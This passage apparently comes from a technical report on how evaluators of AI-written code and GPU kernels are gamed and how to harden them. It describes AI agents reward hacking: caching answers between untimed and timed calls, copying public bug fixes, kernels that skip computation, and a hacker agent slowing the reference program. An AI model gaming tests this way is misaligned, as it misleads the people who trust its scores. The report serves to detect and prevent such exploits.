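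Passing these tests also proves little by itself. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies both relations, because its total is 0 before and after the change. Evaluators therefore have to use these tests alongside the recomputed score, which would be 0 for this program.

### Answers saved from an earlier call

A candidate can exploit repeated test inputs even if it doesn't know them in advance. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the AI agent Twinkle explains how its entry briefly took first place in a public speed contest in 2026. The task was to break matrices down into simpler parts, called eigenvectors and eigenvalues, on a graphics processor. The entry took 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for second place. Twinkle's best version took 29.9 milliseconds without exploiting the repetition.

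The contest's evaluator created its matrices once, called the entry on them without a timer to check the answers, and then timed it on the same matrices. The entry computed and saved the results during the untimed call, then only looked them up during the timed calls. The evaluator checked all the answers again after timing, but they were correct, so no check on the output could have found the problem.

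Some defences are too narrow. Zhong and colleagues list kernels that recognise an input by its address in memory. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, counters this by copying the inputs. But Twinkle's entry identified each matrix from 256 of its values, so it recognised copies too. Clearing the processor's cache between timings didn't affect the answers the entry had saved either.

Even if the matrices are secret, a program can save its answer during the first timed call and reuse it if the evaluator repeats the input. Twinkle's rule is that the evaluator must time each input only once, and the program must not have seen it before. The evaluator can also start a new process for each timed call, but this takes longer and works only if the program can't leave files for the next process.

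Saving answers is good engineering if the finished program will often receive the same input. For such programs, Twinkle suggests that the evaluator report separate running times for new and repeated inputs.

### Fixed seeds and unpredictable seeds

Evaluators usually generate random inputs from a seed, a starting number that determines everything the generator produces. Advice on choosing a seed appears contradictory. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds so that the same candidate always gets the same score, while Twinkle recommends undisclosed seeds that change with every timed call.

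A fixed seed makes errors easy to reproduce, but it also makes the inputs predictable. One of Rajan's examples is a decoder for data stored in DNA. The evaluator had generated its hidden text from a fixed seed, so the decoder generated the same text instead of decoding the data.

The conflict disappears if the evaluator chooses the seed late and keeps a record of it. Repeating a run requires only that somebody knows which seed it used, and a candidate can't contain answers for a seed that didn't exist when the language model wrote it. The procedure is:

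1. Store a copy of the candidate that nobody can change.
2. Draw a long seed from the operating system's source of randomness.
3. Generate the inputs in the evaluator's own process and send the candidate only the inputs.
4. Save the seed, the version of the input generator and the score where no candidate can read them.

The evaluator replays the run by using the saved seed and skipping the second step. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for checking kernels, generates its inputs from a seed so that it can replay any run. The seed has to be long because a candidate program could try every seed if there were only a thousand. If the candidate needs random numbers of its own, it should get a different seed.

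Using a new seed for each candidate makes comparisons less fair, since one candidate may get easier inputs than another. To avoid this, the evaluator can collect a batch of candidates, draw one seed after the last one arrives, and give them all the same inputs. Before comparing them with older programs, it has to run those programs on the new inputs too.

If the evaluator calculates the seed from the candidate's code and a secret number, as in the version of Freivalds' test that calculates its vectors from the output, the same code always gets the same score. But adding a comment changes the seed, so the search could produce many copies of one program and keep the one whose inputs happened to give the highest score.

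If rescoring older programs takes too much compute, the evaluator can keep one secret seed for part of the search and then replace it. Programs will gradually adapt to those inputs even though nobody sees the seed, so the final ranking should use inputs that played no part in the search. Google Cloud's guide also recommends ranking on separate inputs, which protects better than a fixed seed.

### Running a candidate twice and timing it

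Google Cloud's check runs a candidate twice on the same input and tests whether the outputs are identical. It catches none of the four kinds of ready-made answer. Stored answers, copied answers and the results of special code are the same both times. A program that saves its answers benefits from the second run, because it can reuse the answer it saved in the first.

The second run is more useful if the evaluator changes the input slightly. Raising the limit from 19 to 20 in the original list should change the best total from 19 to 20, and a program that still returns 19 is either reusing a saved answer or using a poor method. For large inputs, the evaluator should change values in random places, because a program that identifies a matrix by checking only 256 of its values won't detect a change to any of the others.

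The guide's check for runs that finish in a few microseconds would have missed Twinkle's entry, which took about 1,200 microseconds, most of it spent identifying the matrix. Comparing runs gives better evidence than a fixed time threshold. If a program is much faster on a repeated matrix than on a new one of the same size and type, it is probably saving answers. A slow first call is weaker evidence, because many ordinary programs also compile code or reserve memory when they start.

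### Answers copied from public code

Many benchmarks for coding agents use bugs that public software projects have already fixed. The fix is on the internet, and it may also be in the code history stored in the repository that the agent receives. An agent with access to either source can copy the fix.

Hidden tests can't detect a copy of the original fix. The tests usually come from that fix, and a copy gives the same output as the original for every input. In the formula for random testing, q is therefore 1, so the copy passes however many tests there are. Passing the tests shows that the code works, but not who worked out the solution.

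Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools and has its own model, Composer. The audit found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. The auditing model was given the task descriptions and full transcripts, but not whether each run had passed. It classified 57% of all 731 runs as having found the fix on the public web and 9% as having found it in the repository's history.

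Cursor then repeated the benchmark with both routes closed. It replaced the repository's history with a single entry and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score for the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

The score for Opus 4.8 Max fell by much less than 63% because the model could solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. If the auditor was right, the model copied about 401 of its 637 solutions and worked out the other 236. With both routes closed, it solved about 534 tasks. Even if these included all 236 and all 94 tasks it had failed before, it must have solved at least 204 tasks for which it had previously copied the fix.

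Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, and Jain uses the results to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, which is an unflattering result for the company to publish. Cheating may not explain all of the fall, since an agent without the internet loses access to documentation as well as to fixes. Jain adds that models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

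*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Removing one source of the answer may lead agents to use another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of 66 sessions in which the agents no longer had the repository's history. In 24 of them, the agent downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Dan and colleagues therefore removed the history and blocked every connection except the one to the language model.

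The amount of copying varies greatly between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined successful runs on the original SWE-bench Pro. They confirmed cheating, often through the repository's history, on 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for the later Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the internet and to the history differed between runs, so these figures don't show how much the models themselves changed.

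If an evaluator has to leave the internet open, someone must read the transcripts to check for copying. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of it, such as downloading a patch file, searching for the exact title of a bug report, or running commands that search the repository's history. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, leaves the internet open because its developers want to test agents with all their usual tools. The developers tell agents not to look for solutions to the specific task and call this "surprisingly effective", but they give no figures. General requests not to cheat did little in METR's tests of o3, so an evaluator that relies on such an instruction should measure whether agents follow it.

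If a model memorised a fix during training, the evaluator can't detect this by blocking network access or reading the transcript. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their benchmark, because its fixes are older than the models they tested. To rule out memorisation, the evaluator needs problems whose solutions weren't public when the model was trained.

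## Scoring speed and other noisy measurements

An evaluator can recompute the sum of a packing's radii at any time, because the output contains the radii. But a sorted list looks the same whether the program took a second or an hour to sort it, so the evaluator has to measure speed while the program runs. Counting operations, as with AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, doesn't require a clock, but two programs with equal counts can take very different times on a real machine.

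A timed score can be false because the candidate interfered with the measurement, or simply because timings vary from run to run and a search keeps the luckiest timings.

Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor and do thousands of calculations at once. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels that multiply matrices and do similar work. Faster kernels save money, so many groups now use language models to write them.

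### How KernelBench grades a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 tasks of this kind. Each comes with a reference program written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the candidate has to compute the same thing faster. The grader works as follows:

1. It compiles the candidate and rejects it if this fails.
2. It generates five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape, and runs the reference and the candidate on each. The outputs must agree within a tolerance every time.
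3. It runs the candidate three times without timing it, because first runs are often slow, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. It times the reference in the same way. No other program uses the GPU meanwhile.
4. It divides the reference's mean time by the candidate's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speed-up is 2.

A model's overall score is the share of tasks on which its kernel is correct and its speed-up exceeds a chosen threshold, usually 1.

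The tolerance is necessary because a fast kernel may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. KernelBench's original tolerance was 0.01, and *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened it to 0.0001. If the correct outputs are smaller than 0.01, the looser tolerance may accept a kernel that returns only zeros.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by also testing 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs. The verdicts were the same, with 50 kernels passing every test and the 19 that returned wrong values failing every test. Five inputs therefore seem to catch ordinary mistakes, but a kernel that a search has adapted to the test inputs is harder to catch.

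### False outputs, clocks and reference times

A kernel can be very fast if it skips the work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. A kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a 374-fold speed-up.

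Some kernels have passed without computing anything. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's description of its revised benchmark, lists kernels that returned a block of memory without writing to it. The block still held the reference's answer, so the evaluator compared that answer with itself.

Timing a GPU kernel can go wrong because the CPU only starts the kernel and then carries on with other work. If the timer stops at that point, it measures how long the kernel took to start, not how long it ran. KernelBench avoids this by placing time markers in the GPU's queue of work. But a GPU can have several queues, and markers in one don't cover work in another. The lab lists this among the common faults. A candidate that shares a process with the evaluator can also replace the timing functions.

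A slow reference can inflate the speedup ratio even if the candidate does nothing to cause it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. Changing one PyTorch setting enables them, but KernelBench's reference ran without them. A candidate that only called NVIDIA's own matrix library with these units switched on would therefore look like a major improvement.

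Zhang and colleagues switched the units on for the reference and added hidden correctness tests. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster reference alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17. A slow reference can therefore distort the results more than cheating does. Comparing against the faster setting is fair only if the user accepts its lower precision, as these tests did.

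No single reference implementation suits every task. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, one kernel for computing a model's prediction error ran at 0.91 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch but 24.87 times the speed of compiled PyTorch. Compiled PyTorch is usually faster on larger tasks, but it has a fixed overhead that can take up most of the running time on small ones. An evaluator should compare each candidate with the fastest reference for that task, and also record the time in milliseconds so that others can compare it with other references.

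### Sakana AI's retracted speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The company claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The claimed speedup was about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, but only 1.24 to about 7 times for whole neural networks.

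Sakana AI also published more than 17,000 of the kernels, which let outsiders test them. Those testers could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check.

By 24 February Sakana AI had issued a correction. It said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluator and began revising its paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's preliminary estimate of the real gain as "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times.

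Halfacree reports that before the announcement, the company had already discarded some early kernels because they reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. Discarding them did not fix the evaluator that had accepted them, so continuing the search with the same evaluator would probably produce more kernels that exploit the fault.

Sakana AI's researchers later published a redesigned benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a new search on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 after they excluded more than 80 tasks they considered compromised.

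Most of the excluded tasks had a reference that a language model judged inefficient or redundant. One of them was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, the operation behind the earlier figure of 57. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it takes only one multiplication for each entry of the other matrix. The reference didn't use this shortcut, and a simple kernel that did was 51 times faster. The kernel is correct and the speedup is real, but anyone who noticed the zeros could have matched it in ordinary PyTorch.

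The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore only partly due to cheating. Removing wasted work is useful if real programs contain the same waste, so the Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some tasks with redundant work when it revised KernelBench.

In robust-kbench, a kernel must match the reference to within 0.00001 for several input sizes, starting conditions and random seeds. The evaluator runs it 25 times to warm up, then averages 2,000 timed runs. On an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 11 of the 12 published kernels ran at between 0.9 and 4 times PyTorch's speed, and the other ran at 12.5 times. The researchers also timed the kernels with several methods, which showed the same general pattern but gave different speed-ups.

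The search optimised each kernel's speed for only one input shape. On other shapes, some kernels for simple operations lost much of their speed advantage, though they still gave correct results. If users need kernels to be fast on many shapes, the evaluator has to time them on many shapes.

Kernels marked as correct in the original archive still need checking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, a reviewing program examined the fastest kernel marked as correct. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the program rejected it and examined the next fastest.

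### Timing all of the work

An evaluator can run the candidate kernel before the reference, so that there is no correct answer in memory for the kernel to reuse. If the evaluator supplies the output memory, it can also fill that memory with NaN values before each run. A kernel that writes nothing then returns NaN and fails the comparison.

The evaluator should also check the outputs of the timed runs. Otherwise a kernel could compute the right answer during the correctness test and skip the work during the timed runs. In one of the kernel tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), each timed call gets new input values and the evaluator checks its output. This closed a loophole in an earlier version of the task, where kernels had reused saved answers, as Twinkle's contest entry did.

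Zhang and colleagues test each kernel on the original inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The fake ReLU kernel fails the last test because it returns negative numbers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues keep the input shapes fixed because tuning a kernel to one shape is a normal way to make it faster. Robust-kbench varies the shapes because it is designed to find kernels that work more generally. Either choice is sound if the task description states which shapes the kernel must handle.

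To include all of the work, the evaluator has to wait until every queue on the GPU is empty before it starts the clock, and again before it stops the clock. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) times each kernel with and without this wait. It does not certify the kernel if the wait makes the measured time at least three times longer and the difference is too large and consistent to be noise. The wait would only double the measured time of a kernel that hid half its work, so this test would miss it. An evaluator that always uses the longer time for the score doesn't need to detect hidden work.

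Li and colleagues also record which timing functions are in place before they load the candidate, so they can detect a replacement. Keeping the clock in another process is safer, but the measured time then includes the time taken to pass data between processes. Suppose this takes 5 milliseconds and a kernel's running time falls from 1 millisecond to 0.5. The measured time falls only from 6 milliseconds to 5.5, a speed-up of 1.09. If the evaluator sends 1,000 different inputs at once and passing the data still takes 5 milliseconds, the measured time falls from 1,005 milliseconds to 505, a speed-up of 1.99.

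GPUs keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A kernel that runs repeatedly on the same data can read that data from the cache and look faster than it would in normal use. *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark, clears the cache and fixes the GPU's clock speed, which otherwise changes with temperature and power use. Fixing the clock speed makes comparisons fairer, but the times may differ from those on a GPU in normal use.

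Other programs on the same GPU also disturb the timing, but they don't affect whether an output is correct. *KREX* (2026) found that in a typical 2.6-second evaluation, start-up and compilation took 81% of the time and the timed runs only 8.5%. Several evaluations can therefore share a GPU if each has it to itself during its timed runs.

Running a kernel several times on identical input and comparing the outputs bit for bit can reveal that it reads memory it shouldn't. The company Wafer found a kernel that read past the end of its assigned memory, so its result depended on whatever data was there. An ordinary error tolerance might accept such results, but an exact comparison detects any change between runs. Wafer also releases unused GPU memory between runs, because leftover data could make the results match by accident. The exact comparison can also reject valid kernels, since some add numbers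 in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the last digits. A mismatch in one of these kernels is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

### A physical limit on speed

A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so the evaluator can work out a task's minimum time before running any candidate. The Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100.

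The usual method takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The GPU can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read two matrices and write a third, about 100 million bytes in all, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The calculation and the data transfer can overlap, so the minimum is the longer time, 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears faster has probably skipped some work.

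If the reference takes 0.3 milliseconds, no kernel that does all of this work can have a speed-up above about 2.2. Like the area limit for circle packing, this limit rules out only impossible scores, so a false speed-up of 1.5 would pass.

The limit also assumes a particular way of doing the task. A kernel might legitimately beat a limit calculated for the usual method with 16-bit numbers by using Strassen's method, which needs fewer multiplications, or 8-bit numbers, which allow more operations per second. For a diagonal matrix, any good kernel would beat a limit based on the reference's wasteful calculation. When a time is below the limit, the evaluator should therefore not record a score until somebody has explained the time.

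*SOL-ExecBench* uses such limits to score kernels on 235 tasks. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a fixed baseline and 1 if it reaches the physical limit. This is more informative than a speed-up. If a kernel cuts a task from 10 milliseconds to 5, it has closed most of the gap to the limit when the limit is 4 milliseconds, but only about half when the limit is 0.5. During development, NVIDIA ran its own optimising agent on the tasks and flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking.

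### What the newer checks miss and wrongly reject

The kernel benchmarks of 2026 also check whether the candidate did the work itself. *KernelGenBench* (2026) requires kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. It confirms that a Triton kernel ran by using a profiler, a tool that records what runs on the hardware. This catches programs that contain a kernel but call a ready-made library instead. The profiler check works only on NVIDIA GPUs, so on other hardware the benchmark relies on its other two layers of checks.

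In November 2026, Li and colleagues published an audit of six existing evaluators. They checked whether each of 716 kernels produced correct output, avoided forbidden library code, and had all of its work timed. Of the kernels that an evaluator had accepted and the audit could judge, between 52% and 67% failed at least one check, depending on the evaluator. These figures don't show how common such failures are in practice, because some of the kernels were built for the audit and designed to fail.

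The evaluators also rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, a false rejection rate of 5% to 12%. One likely cause is a ban on library functions regardless of what the kernel uses them for. If a task requires a new kernel for multiplying matrices but allows a library function for a small addition at the end, an evaluator that bans the function everywhere will reject valid solutions that use it.

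Li and colleagues used their stricter audit to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks. It accepted a kernel for only 62 tasks (27%), and at most two of those kernels broke the rules. The six evaluators accepted a kernel for between 40% and 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices broke the rules. If a search can produce more candidates, accepting no kernel is usually less harmful than accepting one that breaks the rules.

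### The fastest of many equal programs

Even code that doesn't try to fake its score gets a slightly different time on each run. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation. If measurements follow the bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs that each take 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond between runs, and the evaluator times each program once. The fastest measurement will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, or 96.8 milliseconds. The reported gain is then about 3%, although all the programs are equally fast.

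| Equal programs, each timed once | Typical distance of the best from the mean | Apparent gain with 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard deviations | 3.9% |

Real timings often have a longer tail on the slow side, because other activity can greatly delay a program but nothing can make it run much faster than usual. In that case, the apparent gain is smaller.

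Averaging repeated runs reduces timing noise. Ouyang and colleagues report that the standard deviation of their 100 timed runs was consistently below 3% of the mean. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 runs cuts the noise from 3% to 0.3%, and the best-scoring of 1,000 equally fast kernels would look only about 1% faster than it really is. But if the GPU was cooler than usual throughout one kernel's test, all 100 runs share the same error, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

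Lucky timings can also block real progress. If the leading program in the database has a recorded time of 96.8 milliseconds but really takes 100, a new program that takes 98 will usually rank below it. The evaluator can correct this by timing the leading program again whenever it becomes a parent and storing the average of all its times.

The programs usually do differ in speed, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true speeds and the timing noise each have a standard deviation of 1%. The combined standard deviation is about 1.4%, so the best of 1,000 will look about 4.6% faster than average. On average, half of that lead is real, and the other half disappears when the evaluator times the program again.

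The same problem affects other noisy scores, such as a trained model's accuracy. If a model labels 80% of images correctly in the long run, its score on 1,000 random images has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models, each tested on a separate random set of 1,000 images, would score about 84%.

### Retesting and paired comparisons

The simplest remedy is to time the winner again and report only the new measurements. The search selected the winner for its fast time, which was partly luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new runs. But if the evaluator retests 20 finalists and reports the best new time, it selects for luck again. The best time among 20 equally fast programs is typically 1.9 standard deviations better than their average. The evaluator should use the second round to choose a winner and a third to measure it.

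The winner also needs a fair comparison with the program it is supposed to beat. A GPU may slow down as it heats up. Suppose two equally fast programs, A and B, run in the order A, A, B, B and take 100, 101, 102 and 103 milliseconds. A averages 100.5 and B averages 102.5, so A looks 2% faster. In the order A, B, B, A, the same drift gives both programs an average of 101.5.

Li and colleagues use this alternating order, starting with two copies of the reference. Because the copies are identical, any clear difference between them must come from the measurement. They use three batches of runs to calculate a range for the ratio of the two times. If the range excludes 1 or is wider than 0.1, they don't report speed-ups.

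A machine can pass this test with a range from 0.95 to 1.05, which is narrow enough to confirm a speed-up of 1.5 but not a gain of 1%. The test will probably also reject some sound machines because it uses so few batches. With two identical programs, there is a one-in-four chance that the same copy will be faster in all three.

A significance threshold sets how large a lead must be for the evaluator to accept it as real. Evaluators commonly accept a lead that equal programs would produce less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 equal candidates, about 50 would pass by luck. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates, but this raises the required lead from about 1.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1% and each candidate is run once, a real gain of 3% would usually fail.

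A single finalist needs a much smaller lead when retested, because the evaluator makes only one comparison. If the evaluator runs the finalist and the old record 16 times each with 1% noise, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is about 0.35%. A lead of 0.6% is enough, and the test takes 32 runs instead of many thousands.

### A 1.4% gain in training a small language model

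The test environment in *Progress over Points* shows how these problems affect a real record. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on validation texts, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to just under three.

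The language model that searches for improvements may edit any part of the training program, but the environment inserts its own training texts, validation texts and loss formula when the run starts. The environment also fixes the length of the validation sequences, because a model predicts better with more preceding text, and blocks changes to the masks that hide later text and other documents from the model. These rules exclude some legitimate ideas, such as a faster way to compute the loss.

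The injected values protect the loss but not the time, so the time still needs the checks described for kernels. The score that guided the search was the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss. A program could halve this score without finishing any sooner by replacing each step with two that each take half as long. The announced record avoids this problem because it uses the total training time and requires the loss to reach 3.28.

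In a search of about 900 programs with OpenAI's o3, the fastest acceptable program trained in 172.68 seconds, which was 2.52 seconds (1.4%) faster than the record of 175.2 seconds. The results give one time for each program, with no measure of how much that time varies.

If 900 programs were equally fast, the shortest measured time would typically be 3.2 standard deviations below the average. Luck alone could therefore explain the gain if the training time had a standard deviation of about 0.45%, or 0.8 seconds. The standard deviation would probably have to be larger, because many of the 900 programs crashed or missed the required loss, which left fewer chances for a lucky time.

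Shorter searches with three other models also beat the record, with times of 173.28, 174.48 and 174.78 seconds. This is weaker support than it seems, because each time is the best of several hundred programs, and noise would tend to put all of them ahead of the record. The winning program's code is better evidence, because it stores the large matrices in a 16-bit format instead of a 32-bit one, which could plausibly save time.

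The loss also varies between training runs. The new program's loss is listed as 3.280, which equals the limit to the precision given. If its average loss were slightly above 3.28, it would still qualify in some runs, and a search would keep the program after one such run.

Running the old and new programs ten times each, in alternating order, would test the gain directly and take about an hour on the same eight GPUs. If run times have a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 seconds, and a real gain of 2.5 seconds would be about seven times as large. The same 20 runs would also show how often each program reaches the required loss.

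## Testing the evaluator by attack and reviewing the winners

An evaluator's author can easily overlook a rule, as with the repeated fives in the number-choosing task. The author can find some gaps by running the evaluator on outputs whose correct verdict is already known, but others appear only when a person or a language model tries to cheat. Neither method finds everything, so somebody also has to review the programs with the highest scores.

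### Outputs with known verdicts

For the packing of 26 circles, with a tolerance of 0.000001, the author could start with these outputs:

| Output | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| An empty list, or no output at all | Reject |
| 26 copies of the same circle of radius 0.1 | Reject |
| 26 centres and 27 radii | Reject |
| A valid packing with one radius replaced by NaN | Reject |
| A valid packing with one touching circle enlarged by 0.000002 | Reject |
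| A 5-by-5 grid of circles of radius 0.1, with a 26th circle in one of the gaps | Accept, score 2.5414 |
| The same packing with the circles in another order | Accept, same score |
| The output of OpenEvolve's starting program, with two circles of radius zero | Accept, score about 0.96 |

The grid is useful because the author can work out its score by hand. The first 25 radii add up to 2.5, and a gap between four circles has room for a radius of about 0.0414. (In the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, OpenEvolve's best score with one model was 2.54142, so its search had probably settled on this packing.)

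Empty outputs need their own test because many conditions hold for them automatically. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early system for evolving code, once passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, because the evaluator checked only that the output was in order.

Constant outputs can reveal a faulty task as well as a faulty evaluator. An author can submit a program that returns only zeros to every task to find those whose correct answer is always zero, as it is in one KernelBench task.

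It is just as important to test that the evaluator accepts valid outputs. Gabor and colleagues found that in 9 of 154 contest problems, the evaluator accepted only one of several valid answers or a test contradicted the problem statement. Three coding agents stored test answers in their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. An evaluator that rejects valid answers can therefore encourage cheating, because an agent may have no honest way to pass.

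To measure false rejections, the evaluator's author needs many legitimate solutions that work in different ways. Even if the evaluator accepts all 30 solutions in an independent sample, it could reject almost 10% of legitimate solutions overall.

These tests cover only the failures their author thinks of. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, including whether they attacked the benchmark before releasing it. The paper's AI auditor, BenchJack, attacked ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

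### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

In their audit, Zhong and colleagues tested how many tasks a language model can pass by cheating. They told three models to pass each of 1,968 computer tasks without solving it, and let them see the task but not the evaluator's code. Another model classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. The hacks came from 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no runs wrongly classed as hacks.

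Some of the 1,968 tasks appear in two benchmarks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,860 distinct tasks in the same collection, which raises the share to about 17%. Both figures measure how many tasks a model can hack when told to, not how often models hack them unprompted.

Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one task, the agent had to write a program that judged the health of disks from diagnostic data. The names of the test files contained words such as "healthy" and "failing", so the agent's program read the names and ignored the data. Renaming the files would block this program but not one that exploits a different weakness, so the evaluator's author has to attack it again after the repair.

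Zhong and colleagues automated this process with three language-model agents. Each round has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts and sees summaries of its failed ones.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and changes the evaluator to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the change. If it fails, the loop discards the change and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

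The loop ends when all three of the hacker's attempts fail, or after ten rounds. Tasks that the solver can't pass in four attempts at the start are left out, because its later failures on them couldn't be used to judge the changes.

The hacker can read the evaluator's code for most of the process, although a real candidate shouldn't be able to. This helps a weaker model find attacks that a stronger one might find without the code. On one kernel task, the hacker found that it could raise the speed-up by slowing down the reference program, and reported a speed-up of 93,862. In 49 attempts without access to the code, a stronger model never tried this.

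The fixers also share a pool of general repairs, so that a repair made for one task can protect others that use the same scoring code. Extra rounds, in which a fixer only copies repairs from the pool, don't count towards the limit of ten. KernelBench's tasks all share one grader. After the loop had run on 100 of them, the evaluator for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own. Together they formed six layers of defence:

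- The reference and the candidate run in separate processes.
- The evaluator saves trusted copies of basic functions before it loads the candidate.
- The candidate can't inspect the evaluator's running code.
- The evaluator rejects outputs that postpone their computation until after the timing.
- The timer waits for all the work on the GPU, and the number of warm-up runs varies.
- The evaluator draws its random seeds unpredictably.

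### How a perfect defence rejected every solution

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For KernelBench, they collected 15 published ways of cheating and had the stronger model try each one about nine times, for a total of 133 attacks. They also collected 49 attacks made without hints and 49 honest solutions. The table shows how many of each the evaluator let through.

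| Evaluator | Known attacks | Unguided attacks | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final evaluator stopped every attack, but it also rejected every legitimate solution. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which didn't use the standard PyTorch function that the task instructions recommend for loading a custom kernel. When the fixer blocked that function, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the change.

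After the loop had ended, the researchers showed the fixer a legitimate solution that the evaluator had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer loosened two defences. In the final evaluator, this let the legitimate solutions pass again without letting any attacks through. The same change to the round 5 evaluator let 61% of unguided attacks succeed, so much of that version's apparent security had come from rejecting everything. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also accepts legitimate solutions.

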